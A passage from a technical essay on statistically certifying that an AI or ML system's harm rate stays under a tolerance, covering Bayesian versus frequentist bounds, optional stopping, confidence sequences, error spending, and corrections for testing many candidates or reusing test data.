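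When an estimate has a standard error of 1 and the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an ordinary 95% credible interval contains a true value of 0 over 99% of the time. It contains a true value of 3 only 41% of the time, because the prior pulls the interval too far towards zero. Yu and Hoff's interval would have 95% coverage in both cases, but it would be wider than a standard confidence interval when the estimate was far from the prior's centre.

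For a normal estimate with known standard error, even a prior concentrated on the correct value shortens the interval by only about 15% on average.

Yu and Hoff's method offers no gain for certifying a single harm rate, because a one-sided bound already puts its whole 5% error probability on one side. If a constraint requires the difference between two groups to stay within limits in both directions, a developer can run two one-sided tests at 5% each and get much of the benefit without a prior. The method is more useful for publishing harm rates for many topics, where each topic needs an interval with reliable coverage and the other topics give some idea of where its rate should lie.

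### Must a Bayesian test meet a frequentist error rate?

Bayesians can object that a false certification rate averages over datasets that might have occurred, while the developer has only one dataset and wants to know what it implies.

A test centre might run 240 trials on a randomly chosen half of its candidates and 700 on the other half, and certify any candidate that causes no harms. A barely unsafe candidate passes the short test 9.0% of the time and the long one 0.1%, so the overall rate is 4.5%, which meets a 5% limit. But a buyer who knows that a candidate had the short test would be wrong to take comfort from the long tests given to others. Most frequentists would agree, and would compute the error rate for the test that the candidate had. Bayesians go further and condition on everything observed, including the results.

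Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, argue for this from axioms of rational choice. If someone's preferences between uncertain options meet certain consistency conditions, such as transitivity, their degrees of belief must follow the rules of probability and change by Bayes' theorem, and their decisions must be guided by expected utility. Sosa et al. call the idea of repeating an experiment under similar conditions "abstract (and quite unnatural)".

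These axioms require beliefs to be consistent with one another but place almost no limit on the prior. They even permit the earlier prior that certifies every candidate without any data. Martin therefore insists on calibration. He argues that beliefs meant to persuade other people must rarely be wrong, and proposes that a method should assign a false claim a degree of belief above 1 − α at most a fraction α of the time. Ordinary probabilities can't meet this condition for every claim, so he recommends degrees of belief that need not add to 100%. Poor tracking data could then support neither "collision" nor "no collision".

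Balch and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude from the satellite example that the frequentists are right and the Bayesians are wrong, because the example uses a flat prior nobody believes and a cut-off nobody should want. A Bayesian operator who thought a collision 1,000 times as bad as a manoeuvre would move the satellite whenever the collision probability was above 0.1%. At σ = 5, this rule is almost identical to the recalibrated test.

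The Bayesian and frequentist operators act differently when tracking gets worse. At σ = 10, the Bayesian operator keeps the 0.1% cut-off and fails to avoid 20% of glancing collisions. Above σ = 22, the Bayesian operator never moves the satellite, because so few of the manoeuvres would prevent a collision. A frequentist who has promised to catch 95% of collisions must keep moving it, however much fuel that uses. If the prior describes real encounters, the Bayesian rule has the lower expected loss. If the prior is a convenient default, the calculated expected loss isn't real, and the false certification rate is one of the few properties of the test that another person can verify.

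Martin partly agrees, writing that genuine prior information should be used where it exists and that false confidence is then not a concern. His argument is aimed at default priors, where the case for checking is strongest. A prior based on records also needs the check if developers can change which candidates they submit.

### How the FDA handles the question

Drug regulators face the same dispute, since approving an ineffective drug resembles certifying an unsafe candidate. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the non-binding draft discussed in the previous section, allows a frequentist or a Bayesian guarantee, depending on the purpose of the prior.

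A company can calibrate its test to a false positive rate, typically 2.5%. It requires the posterior probability that the drug works to exceed a cut-off c, chosen so that an ineffective drug passes no more often than that rate. For simple designs it can derive c algebraically, and for complicated ones it simulates many trials of an ineffective drug and counts the successes. The guidance suggests this approach for priors that carry little information and for adaptive trials, whose design changes as results arrive (covered in the section on looking at results early). In the running example, a 2.5% limit would require 368 clean trials.

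Under the guidance, the usual 2.5% criterion may not be appropriate for trials that borrow outside evidence. The Clopper–Pearson result above suggests why, since strict calibration can cancel the benefit of borrowing. A company may instead interpret the posterior directly and argue, for example, that a 98% probability that the drug works is high enough because it leaves only a 2% probability that it doesn't. The FDA must agree to this, and the prior must accurately reflect the outside evidence. The guidance also permits criteria that weigh the harm of approving a bad drug against the harm of rejecting a good one.

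Companies that take the direct route must still report the design's performance, averaged over a prior. One recommended measure is the share of positive conclusions that are correct. The guidance distinguishes the *analysis prior*, which the company uses to compute the posterior, from *design priors*, which generate the true values in the simulations. Trying several design priors, including pessimistic ones, shows how much the test depends on its analysis prior being right.

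We can apply this to the 191-trial test, with the Jeffreys prior as the analysis prior. One design prior is the earlier pool of 900 barely unsafe candidates and 100 that do harm at a rate of 0.07%. About 132 unsafe and 87 safe candidates pass, so 60% of the certificates are wrong. If the pool instead has 500 of each kind, 14% are wrong. In both cases, every certified candidate has a posterior probability of violation below 5% under the Jeffreys prior.

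Even on the direct route, the FDA asks companies to simulate conflicts between the prior and the data, including the case where the drug has no effect in the patients being studied. Simulating that case gives the false positive rate. The company doesn't have to keep this rate below 2.5%, but the FDA can see it before agreeing to the design.

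## Looking at the results before testing is finished

Every test so far has had a number of trials fixed in advance. In practice, results arrive a few at a time, and a developer who has planned 628 trials and seen 299 clean ones will want to stop there. Statisticians use the term *optional stopping* for choosing when to end a test based on the results so far. This section assumes that the candidate stays the same throughout testing. The next section covers the further problems that arise when the developer changes it between looks.

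*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces complaints about looking at results early back to the 1940s, when William Feller noticed the practice in research on extra-sensory perception. The paper also cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant. Researchers can do this without feeling that they are cheating. One researcher, who was lead author on a study of "power posing", recalled that testing subjects in batches and checking the effect along the way "seemed like saving money". She later disowned the study's conclusion.

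### Several chances to pass

Suppose a developer applies the Clopper–Pearson test at each sample size below and stops at the first pass. The table extends the earlier two-look example and shows the chance that a candidate with a 1% harm rate passes.

| Trials | Harms allowed | First passes at this look | Has passed by now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| 628 | 2 | 1.8% | 9.3% |
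| 773 | 3 | 1.4% | 10.7% |

To pass for the first time at 473 trials, the candidate must do harm exactly once in the first 299 trials and never in the next 174. The probability of this is 299 × 0.01 × 0.99^472, or 2.6%. Three looks nearly double the error rate rather than tripling it, because they share data.

Checking after every trial is no worse than checking only at these points, because the number of harms never falls. A candidate that would pass at 400 trials with no harms would already have passed at 299. If a developer checks after every trial until the rule allows nine harms, at about 1,570 trials, a candidate with a true harm rate of 1% has between a 15% and 16% chance of passing.

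If the developer can keep testing indefinitely, the chance rises to 100%. For large samples, the candidate passes when its observed harm rate is about 1.6 standard errors below 1%. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that the gap between the observed rate and the true one, measured in standard errors, eventually exceeds any fixed number, though this can take a very long time. The statistician Francis Anscombe called this practice "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

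Repeated looks increase wrongful passes mainly when the true harm rate is near the tolerance. At a harm rate of 2%, the observed rate soon settles too far above 1% for the algorithm to pass by chance, so unlimited looks raise the pass rate only from 0.24% to about 0.30%.

### Spending the error in instalments

The simplest correction, known as *error spending*, is to plan the looks and divide the 5% among them. The developer then chooses a passing rule for each look so that the chance of a first pass at that look stays within its share.

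If three looks share a 5% error limit equally, the first needs 0.99^n ≤ 1.67%, or 408 trials without harm. A candidate with one harm in those 408 trials can pass at the second look if it causes no more. At p = 1%, the chance of passing this way is 408 × 0.01 × 0.99^(n − 1), which is small enough at n = 548. The same calculation puts the third look at 672 trials, with up to two harms allowed. The total false certification rate is then just under 5.0%.

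| How the 5% is spent | No harms | One harm | Two harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction (actual error 9.3%) | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Equal shares | 408 | 548 | 672 |
| 4% first, then 0.5% and 0.5% | 321 | 639 | 801 |

Spending most of the allowed error on the first look lets it happen after close to 299 trials, but increases the number of trials needed if a single harm occurs. The developer has to choose the schedule before seeing any results. Someone who planned to use the second row but switches to the third after 321 clean trials has an extra chance of certifying an unsafe algorithm.

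Even with the correction, looking early saves trials on average. A candidate with a harm rate of 0.1% passes the equal-shares test 97% of the time, using about 467 trials on average. The same candidate is equally likely to pass a single test of 628 trials that allows up to two harms, but that test always uses all 628.

A Bayesian tester can run the same plan by lowering the cut-off for the posterior probability of violation. With a uniform prior, the cut-offs for the three equal-shares looks are about 1.6%, 2.6% and 3.6% instead of 5%. The FDA's draft guidance suggests this calibration for adaptive trials.

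### Bounds that hold at every look

Error spending works when the developer can keep to a schedule. It is less convenient when testing may end because the budget runs out, a deadline moves, or a manager has seen enough. For those cases the developer needs a *confidence sequence*, a series of confidence bounds that all hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. In symbols,

Pr(p ≤ Uₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ.

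An ordinary confidence bound satisfies Pr(p ≤ Uₙ) ≥ 1 − δ separately for each n. A time-uniform bound satisfies the stronger condition Pr(p ≤ Uₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ, so it remains valid when testers look at the results before testing is finished.

The betting bound from the earlier section already gives such a sequence. Its gambler starts with one dollar and bets that harm is rarer than some rate m. If she is wrong, she has at most a 5% chance of finishing a fixed number of trials with 20 dollars. *Ville's inequality* extends that limit to her chance of ever having 20 dollars:

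Pr(Mₙ ≥ 1/δ for some n) ≤ δ,

where Mₙ is her money after n trials.

To prove this, suppose she stops as soon as she reaches 20 dollars. Her expected money is still at most one dollar, because no stopping strategy makes a fair game profitable. If she reaches 20 dollars with probability P, her expected money is at least 20P, so P is at most 1/20.

In *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values*, Shafer, Shen and colleagues (2011) trace this argument to Jean Ville's 1939 thesis. A *martingale* is a process whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value. They call a martingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative a *test martingale*. They say the gambler's highest total so far exaggerates the evidence, because she may since have lost much of it. Ville's inequality limits how far this exaggeration can mislead, so a developer who certifies when her total reaches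 20 dollars stays within the 5% error limit, even if later harms cut the total to five dollars. Withdrawing the certificate at that point would be sensible and can only lower the error rate.

To turn the game into a bound, the developer imagines one gambler for every possible m and keeps the rates that no gambler has refuted. These rates form a confidence set, which is updated as results arrive. Chang (2026), in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, gives the argument for stopping based on this sequence of sets. Suppose the developer stops when the whole set lies within the tolerance. If p is above the tolerance, the set must exclude p at that moment, and the probability that the set ever excludes p is at most δ.

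The half-stakes bet in the earlier section needed 595 trials without a harm, compared with 299 for a fixed test. It needs more trials because it lets the tester stop at any time and can still certify the algorithm after a harm or two.

### The posterior ignores the stopping rule

A Bayesian who looks early and often computes exactly the same posterior as one who fixed the sample size. Suppose testing stopped after n trials with k harms. The probability of seeing these results in this order, and of stopping there, is

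p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) × s,

where s is 1 if the stopping rule says to stop at this point and 0 if it doesn't. Since s depends only on the results, it is the same for every p. Bayes' rule divides by the total over all p, so s cancels. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, give this argument for comparing two hypotheses, and trace the principle behind it to George Barnard in the 1940s.

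With one harm in 473 trials, a uniform prior gives a posterior probability of violation just under 5%, whether the developer planned 473 trials or continued testing after failing at 299 trials. The frequentist error rate is about 5% for the first plan and 7.6% for the second.

The cancellation fails if the decision to stop uses evidence about p that isn't in the data. For example, a developer might stop because a colleague has just found the candidate doing harm in another test, which isn't among the 473 results. The cancellation also fails if the harm rate drifts and the model assumes that it doesn't. If requests are easier at weekends, a rule that stops after a good run will tend to stop at a weekend, when the harm rate is lower than usual.

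The posterior also stays *calibrated*, provided that p really comes from the prior. Suppose we group all the results at which testing might stop with a posterior probability of violation of, say, 4%. For each result x in the group, the probability of x together with a violation is 4% of the probability of x. Adding these up over the group shows that, when testing stops at one of these results, the probability of a violation is 4%, regardless of why testing stopped. Jeffrey Rouder demonstrated this by simulation in 2014, and Hendriksen and colleagues prove it in a general setting.

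A numerical check uses the earlier pool, in which 900 candidates do harm at a rate of 0.1% and 100 at a rate of 2%, with the pool as the prior. The posterior probability of violation first drops below 5% after 39 trials with no harm, or after 196 trials with one harm. After 39 trials, about 866 safe and 45 unsafe candidates pass. If the tester continues with the rest, about 29 more safe candidates and one or two more unsafe ones pass at 196 trials. At both points, 5.0% of the certificates issued are wrong.

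Suppose instead that a developer hides results, restarting the count after every harm and eventually reporting "299 clean trials in a row" without mentioning the rest. A candidate that does harm in 2% of trials takes about 21,000 trials on average to produce such a run, and one at 1% takes about 1,900. Every candidate that doesn't do harm on every use will eventually produce one, so the report alone carries no information about p. A buyer with a uniform prior should still put the probability of violation at 99%, while the usual formula gives 4.9%.

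Giordano (2026), in *A careful look at a commonly cited case of purported Bayesian p-hacking*, makes much the same distinction. In his analysis, stopping on a favourable result does not change the posterior if the stopping rule is certain to end the experiment eventually, whatever the true value, but rerunning an experiment and publishing only the favourable run does. A safety test that ends at certification or after 5,000 trials, whichever comes first, satisfies his condition, as long as the developer also reports the tests that end without certification.

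### At one unsafe rate, or under the wrong prior

Calibration averages over the prior. At a single unsafe harm rate, repeated looks hurt a credible bound as much as a confidence bound.

The uniform prior's rule requires one fewer trial than Clopper–Pearson at each look, so its pass rates at p = 1% are almost the same as Clopper–Pearson's: 5.0% with one look, 9.4% with three, and between 15% and 16% by the look that allows nine harms. With the Beta(1, 200) prior, adding two looks raises the pass rate from 37% to 46%.

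A wrong prior does more damage the more often testers look at the results. An example is testing the other pool described earlier, which has 900 barely unsafe candidates and 100 that do harm at a rate of 0.07%, with the uniform prior.

| Looks | Unsafe candidates certified | Safe candidates certified | Share of certificates that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 45 | 81 | 36% |
| Three | 85 | 99 | 46% |
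| Ten | about 140 | 100 | about 58% |

After three looks, nearly every safe candidate has been certified, so almost all candidates certified later are unsafe. Each of the roughly 240 certified candidates has at most a 5% posterior probability of violating the constraint under the uniform prior.

The prior fails here because it places very little probability on unsafe rates just above the 1% tolerance, where these candidates are. Although 99% of its probability lies above the tolerance, nearly all of that is at rates like 20% or 60%, which a few dozen clean trials rule out.

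Repeated looks do much less harm when the prior puts all its unsafe weight just above 1%. The conservative method described earlier does this, giving a 50% probability to a harm rate of 0.01% or less and assuming that any other candidate is barely unsafe. It certifies an algorithm only if the data are at least 19 times as likely at 0.01% as at just above 1%. This likelihood ratio equals the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the unsafe rate. If the true rate is just above 1%, Ville's inequality therefore limits the probability that the ratio ever reaches 19 to 1/19, or 5.3%, however often the developer looks. The same bound holds at every higher harm rate. With 90% prior confidence in safety, however, a ratio of 2.1 is enough to certify, and the bound rises to 47%.

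A Bayes factor, like the likelihood ratio above, is a fair game when the hypothesis being tested is a single value. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2020) shows that its expected value under that hypothesis is then exactly one, and that this usually fails when the hypothesis covers a range of values, as "the harm rate is above 1%" does.

### Should the stopping rule count?

Many Bayesians consider it a virtue that their conclusions do not depend on the stopping rule. Under the *likelihood principle*, all the evidence that an experiment gives about p is in the likelihood, so two developers who observe the same harms in the same trials have the same evidence, whatever either would have done had the results been different. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage concluded in 1963 that it is "entirely appropriate to collect data until a point has been proven or disproven".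 *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) gives the intuition that stopping on favourable data makes those data more likely, but by the same factor under both hypotheses. The paper even concludes that undisclosed optional stopping does no harm when the analyst reports a Bayes factor.

That is right for someone who believes the prior. The dispute is about what happens to everyone else.

In 1984 the statisticians Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin accepted the formal result but warned that errors in the prior have worse consequences when the decision to stop depends on the data. In their example, an analyst computes 95% intervals from a flat prior, but the true values cluster around a centre. Data-dependent stopping moved the intervals' coverage further from 95%, and the effect grew as the true values clustered more tightly.

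de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, repeated Rouder's simulations and then changed one thing. The setting was a test of whether a new fertiliser alters the average height of wheat from one metre, with a standard default prior on the size of the effect. When they drew the effect from that prior, the posterior odds were calibrated with and without optional stopping, as Rouder had found. They then fixed the true average at 1.3 metres. With ten observations each time, calibration was slightly off. When they instead sampled until the odds reached 10 to 1, or 25 observations, the reported odds were on average well above the odds actually observed across 20,000 simulated experiments per hypothesis. Other plausible values gave similar results.

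This experiment concerns an average height with small samples, so the size of its error doesn't carry over to harm rates, but the tables above show the same pattern there. Rouder's defenders can fairly answer that fixing the effect at one value tests a guarantee the posterior doesn't give. De Heide and Grünwald have a strong reply, which is that most people who use default priors don't believe them.

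They asked several Bayesians who use the Jeffreys prior for testing whether they would take a bet that wins 11 cents if a yes/no rate is within one percentage point of 0 or 100%, and loses a dollar if it is between 49% and 51%. The prior puts about ten times as much probability on the first range as on the second, so someone who believed it should happily accept, but most declined.

The Jeffreys prior depends on the stopping rule. For a fixed number of trials it is Beta(½, ½), but for a test that runs until the first harm it is the improper Beta(0, ½). Suppose the first harm occurs on trial 300. With the same data, a developer who had planned 300 trials gets a 95% limit of about 1.3% and fails, while one who had planned to stop at the first harm gets 0.995% and passes. A tester who chooses this prior because it is "objective" therefore can't also claim that stopping rules don't matter.

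Who chooses when to stop testing also matters. A hospital that runs its own tests and has a carefully considered prior can look at the results whenever it likes. A developer who wants the certificate, chooses when to stop and uses a default prior could keep testing until the results look favorable, which is what frequentists worry about. The regulator then needs an error rate that holds at each unsafe p, though the developer can still use a prior to meet that requirement.

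### The prior-posterior ratio

The fair-game argument works for a single harm rate, so the developer can apply it to every possible rate separately. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2021), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, do this by dividing the prior density at each rate by the posterior density at the same rate:

Rₙ(p) = π₀(p) / πₙ(p).

A large ratio means the data have made p much less plausible than it was at the start. The 95% confidence set contains every p whose ratio is below 20.

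To see why this works, suppose p is the true harm rate, and let h be the probability of harm on the next trial according to the prior and the data so far. By Bayes' rule, a harm multiplies Rₙ(p) by h/p and a clean trial multiplies it by (1 − h)/(1 − p). A harm has true probability p, so the expected multiplier is

p × h/p + (1 − p) × (1 − h)/(1 − p) = h + (1 − h) = 1.

The ratio at the true rate therefore starts at one, and its expected value after the next trial always equals its current value. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so with probability at least 95% the true rate stays in the set at every look. This holds for any prior that gives the true rate positive density, provided the developer fixes the prior before the first trial.

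After n clean trials with a uniform prior, the posterior density at p is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. To exclude 1% and everything above it, the developer needs

(n + 1) × 0.99^n ≤ 0.05,

which first happens at 984 trials. With a Beta(1, b) prior, the factor n + 1 becomes 1 + n/b, and b = 100 brings the requirement down to 472.

| Prior used in the ratio | Trials needed with no harms | Trials needed with one harm |
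|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 984 | 1,262 |
| Beta(1, 100), expecting about 1% | 472 | 717 |
| Beta(1, 10000), expecting about 0.01% | 302 | 773 |
| Beta(10, 90), expecting 10% | about 4,060 | about 4,260 |

The false certification rate is at most 5% in every row, even if the developer checks the results after each trial and sets no stopping point in advance. A prior that greatly overestimates harm quadruples the data needed but does not lead to more unsafe candidates being certified. With an overconfident prior, the number of trials needed is within three of the fixed test's 299 if no harm occurs, but rises because of that overconfidence if one does.

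With the same Beta(1, 100) prior, the ordinary credible bound certifies a candidate after 199 clean trials. A barely unsafe candidate has a 13.5% chance of passing at that point, and further looks add to that chance. The ratio requires 472 clean trials, 273 more, but its guarantee does not depend on the prior being right.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest a uniform prior for anyone with no idea of the truth, and add that the penalty is relatively small when a riskier prior turns out wrong. In the table, this holds for the two priors weighted towards low harm rates, but not for Beta(10, 90). The uniform prior is also a poor default for certifying rare harms, since it needs twice as many trials as Beta(1, 100) when no harm occurs and still needs more when one does.

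Their paper applies the ratio to sampling without replacement from a finite population, which suits a developer with a fixed archive of requests. In one of their examples, an urn holds 650 green balls and 350 red ones. After 61 draws, the confidence sequence shows that most of the balls are green, and after all 1,000 it contains only the exact count. With an archive of 10,000 requests, the developer could stop at any point and have a valid bound on the number that lead to harm, or test every request and get the exact number.

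The calculation requires only a prior and a posterior, so it also works for models with many unknowns, including the Gaussian processes discussed in a later section. But like the earlier bounds, it covers only harms that raters catch.

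## Testing many candidates and reusing test data

A developer whose candidate fails the safety test will usually change the candidate and test again. Each new candidate is another chance to release something unsafe. Whether the test needs a *multiplicity correction*, which makes it stricter to account for the several chances to pass, depends on what the developer repeats and what counts as success.

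| Situation | What the developer releases | Frequentist correction |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate, several constraints | the candidate, if it passes every test | none |
| Several candidates, each with fresh data | any candidate that passes | divide δ among the candidates |
| Several candidates, one reused test set | any candidate that passes | divide δ among all the candidates that earlier results could have led to |
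| A new version of a certified system | the new version, if it passes | test it as a new candidate, and divide δ among the updates |

### Every constraint, or any candidate

Suppose a chatbot must meet five constraints, each a 1% limit on a different kind of harm, and it violates the limit on dangerous medical advice. The developer can release it only if it passes the medical test by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other four tests can only make release less likely. The false certification rate therefore stays within 5% even though all five tests use δ = 5%. (The 10% limit given earlier for two constraints comes from adding their separate guarantees. It ignores the fact that one fixed candidate has to pass both tests.)

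*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) proves the same point with p-values. In the running example, the p-value is the probability of seeing at most the observed number of harms if the harm rate were exactly 1%. For 299 clean trials, it is 4.95%. A candidate passes if its p-value is at most δ. With several constraints, the largest p-value is a valid p-value for the whole set.

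Safe candidates are more likely to be rejected when they must pass several tests. A candidate that causes each of five kinds of harm at a rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of passing any one 299-trial test, but only a 22% chance of passing all five on separate data. A developer who wants to publish all five upper bounds with 95% confidence that all are right does need a correction, because any of the five could be wrong.

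The chance of certifying an unsafe candidate can exceed δ when a developer tests several and needs only one to pass. Suppose a developer trains ten candidates, all just above the 1% tolerance, and tests each on fresh data with δ = 5%. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

Each test here works correctly on its own, and few people would ask for a correction if ten unrelated companies had each submitted one candidate. But a developer who tests candidates until one passes is running a single procedure, and that procedure releases an unsafe model 40% of the time. In the Seldonian definition, the whole loop is the algorithm a(D), so the 5% limit should apply to the loop.

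The *Bonferroni correction* divides δ by the number of candidates, much as the diabetes algorithm divided it among 28 bounds. With ten candidates, each gets 0.5%. A test with no harms must then satisfy 0.99^n ≤ 0.005, which takes 528 trials instead of 299. A test that allows one harm takes 740 instead of 473.

The correction grows slowly, adding about 229 clean trials per candidate for every tenfold increase in the number of candidates. A hundred candidates need 757 clean trials each, and a thousand need 986. A developer who can't say in advance how many attempts there will be can give the first candidate half of δ, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, because these shares never add up to more than δ. The first candidate needs 368 clean trials, and each later one needs about 69 more than the one before.

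### Choosing a setting on the test data

Sometimes the candidates are settings of one system. A filter might block any response whose risk score is above a threshold, and the developer wants the highest threshold that keeps the harm rate within 1%. One set of trials can measure the harm rate at every threshold, because the developer can work out afterwards which responses each threshold would have blocked.

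*Fixed-sequence testing* handles this without dividing δ. Before seeing the data, the developer lists the thresholds from strictest to loosest. The developer then tests each in turn at the full 5% level and stops at the first one that fails. The procedure can't certify any unsafe threshold without passing the first unsafe one on the list, so the chance of certifying any is at most 5%. With ten thresholds, 299 clean trials are enough, compared with 528 under Bonferroni.

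The order of testing does affect whether the developer can certify any threshold. If the strictest threshold, which is tested first, fails because of one unlucky harm, the developer can't certify any of the others, however good they look. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore also allow testing to start at several thresholds, with δ divided among them.

Learn then Test turns this into a general recipe. The developer lists the settings, computes a p-value for each, and applies any method that limits the chance of even one wrong pass, such as Bonferroni or fixed-sequence testing. The result is a list of certified settings with the guarantee

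Pr(every setting on the list meets the tolerance) ≥ 1 − δ.

Because the guarantee covers the whole list, the developer may pick the most useful setting on it by looking at the same data again.

A third method, *sequential graphical testing*, gives each setting a share of δ and, when it certifies a setting, passes that setting's share on to its neighbours. Angelopoulos and colleagues used it on an image classifier with two thresholds and about a million possible pairs. The classifier could reject at most 5% of ordinary images as unfamiliar, and for the images it accepted, its list of possible labels could omit the right one at most 1% of the time. With 8,000 calibration images and δ = 10%, the chosen pair broke a constraint in 10% of 1,000 random splits of the data. The method therefore used its full error allowance, while Bonferroni typically uses much less and so certifies fewer settings.

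These methods require the developer to fix the list of settings before seeing the calibration data. A model retrained after the developer reads the results is not on that list, so the methods do not cover it.

### What a refusal gives away

Suppose a candidate causes harm on 10% of prompts. It causes harm in about 30 trials of a 299-trial test, so it fails. The developer reads the transcripts, adds a rule that blocks those 30 prompts word for word, and runs the same test again. If the model's other responses don't change, the patched candidate is certain to pass, but its harm rate in use is still about 10%.

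Because the second candidate was built from the test data, the correction must cover every second candidate the results could have led to, so dividing δ by two isn't enough. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that if k bits are enough to describe everything the developer has learned from the test data, the error probability grows by a factor of at most 2^k. This is because the developer could have learned at most 2^k different things, each leading to one candidate, and a Bonferroni correction can cover all of those candidates.

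The table applies this count to up to ten tests on one set of prompts, where only a clean run passes.

| What the developer learns and does | Possible candidates | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests one candidate | 1 | 299 |
| Learns only pass or fail, stops at the first pass | 10 | 528 |
| Learns only pass or fail, stops at the second pass | 55 | 697 |
| Learns only pass or fail, always runs ten tests | 1,023 | 988 |
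| Learns the number of harms, stops at the first pass | about 10^35 | about 8,400 |
| Reads the transcripts | too many to count | no useful limit |

The second row is the same as for fresh data. Before the fourth test, the developer can only have heard "fail" three times, so the fourth candidate could have been written down at the start. A test centre that keeps its prompts secret and reports only the verdict can reuse them for ten attempts at no extra cost beyond Bonferroni. Reporting how many harms each candidate caused raises the requirement sixteenfold. (These are worst-case figures. Most developers don't try to exploit the counts, but the test can't tell who does.)

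Dwork and colleagues also give an algorithm, *Thresholdout*, for developers who need numbers. It controls the developer's access to the held-out data. When the developer requests a candidate's average score, the algorithm compares the averages on the training and held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training average, which the developer could have computed anyway. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out average plus random noise and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

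The noise makes the answers *differentially private*, meaning that changing any single trial barely changes the probability of any answer. This keeps a developer from detecting one trial's influence and tailoring a candidate to it. With probability 1 − β, every answer given before the budget runs out is within a chosen margin τ of the truth. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

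This method needs far too much data for a 1% tolerance. With the constants in the theorem, answering ten questions with a budget of one, a margin of half a percentage point and 95% confidence would require about 410 million held-out trials. Dwork and colleagues chose some constants for simplicity, so the true requirement is probably much lower. Even so, the method is better suited to large datasets and coarse measurements than to rare harms.

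### Approving a series of modifications

Medical test sets are small and expensive, so developers of medical software have a strong reason to reuse them. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) look for corrections that work with a few hundred cases. The team includes FDA researchers, and the agency is interested in letting companies update machine learning software in medical devices while keeping it safe and effective.

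Their procedures reveal only one bit per test, whether the modification was approved, so up to 2^T − 1 modifications are possible across T tests (fourth row of the table). To avoid dividing δ evenly among all of them, the procedures recycle it by passing a test's share to later tests whenever that test approves a modification. If the approval was right, the test made no error and its share is still available. If it was wrong, an error has already occurred, so later approvals can't change whether there is at least one.

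Two refinements reduce the correction further. Successive versions of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so their test results are correlated, and Bonferroni overestimates the chance that at least one result is wrong. The first refinement calculates this correlation for the versions actually tested. In the second, the developer writes down in advance exactly how they would update the model if nobody looked at the test results. The closer the actual updates are to that plan, the smaller the correction.

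One simulation modeled a developer trying to cheat. The starting model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer tested 50 changes on the same 100 cases, keeping any that passed and pushing further in the same direction. Without a correction, at least one bad change passed a test with a nominal 10% error level in 75% of 400 runs. By the end, the model's AUC (the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) had fallen by 0.025 on average, although the test results indicated a rise of at least 0.02. All the corrected procedures kept the error rate within 10%.

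A second simulation modeled an honest developer whose model improved with more training data. With 800 test cases and up to 15 tests, plain Bonferroni approved an average of two modifications, recycling alone approved 4.5, and the version with a written plan approved 5.5. On intensive-care records, where the model predicted dangerously low blood pressure, the ranking was the same but the gaps were smaller.

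Recycling helps only after an approval. A developer with nine refusals in a row has recovered no shares, so the procedure is ordinary Bonferroni with unequal shares, apart from any gain from the correlations. It therefore suits updates to a good system better than repeated attempts to get a bad one approved.

### Selecting and certifying on the same data

Sample splitting, which the Seldonian algorithms use, avoids these corrections but leaves less data for each stage. A policy that looks safe on one half may fail on the other by chance. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses *algorithmic stability* to select and certify on the same data. A selection method is ε-stable if changing one observation changes the probability of any selection by a factor of at most e^ε. This is the same condition as differential privacy.

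Their algorithm starts with a fixed list of policies and computes a confidence bound for each constraint. It adds random noise to each policy's worst bound, and keeps the policies that clear a noisy threshold, up to a maximum number. It then recomputes the bounds for the survivors at a stricter level, and returns the best one that passes or, if none does, the existing policy. For n observations and an error level α, the stricter level is

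α′ = (α − ν) exp(−nε²/2 − ε√(n ln(2/ν)/2)),

where ν is a small number chosen to make α′ as large as possible. The settings in the paper turn a 10% error level into about 8.1%. Ten survivors share that 8.1%, so each gets about 0.8%, whereas Bonferroni over the paper's 2,949 policies would leave each with 0.003%.

The main experiment concerned which users should receive text messages from a large consumer technology company. A new policy had to keep more users without raising messaging costs by more than 50%. With 12,000 observations and bounds valid at any sample size, SNPL found an acceptable policy in 99.3% of 300 simulations. Data splitting and Bonferroni each found one in at most 34%. SNPL never returned a policy that broke a constraint, according to estimates from the full test set.

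The result did not carry over to a synthetic experiment with clearer differences between 2,500 policies, where Bonferroni found an acceptable policy 54% of the time and SNPL only 20%. The noise may explain both results. Under the paper's formulas, it has a scale of at least 29 at 12,000 observations, while the outcomes lie between 0 and 1. If the code follows the formulas, the few surviving policies are close to a random selection, so SNPL does well when most policies on the list are acceptable. In that case, a developer could do about as well by picking ten policies at random beforehand and applying Bonferroni to them.

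SNPL still requires holding some data back. Cho and colleagues had about 1.2 million observations but used most of them to build the list of policies, which left roughly 13,000 for selection and certification.

### Does a Bayesian need a correction?

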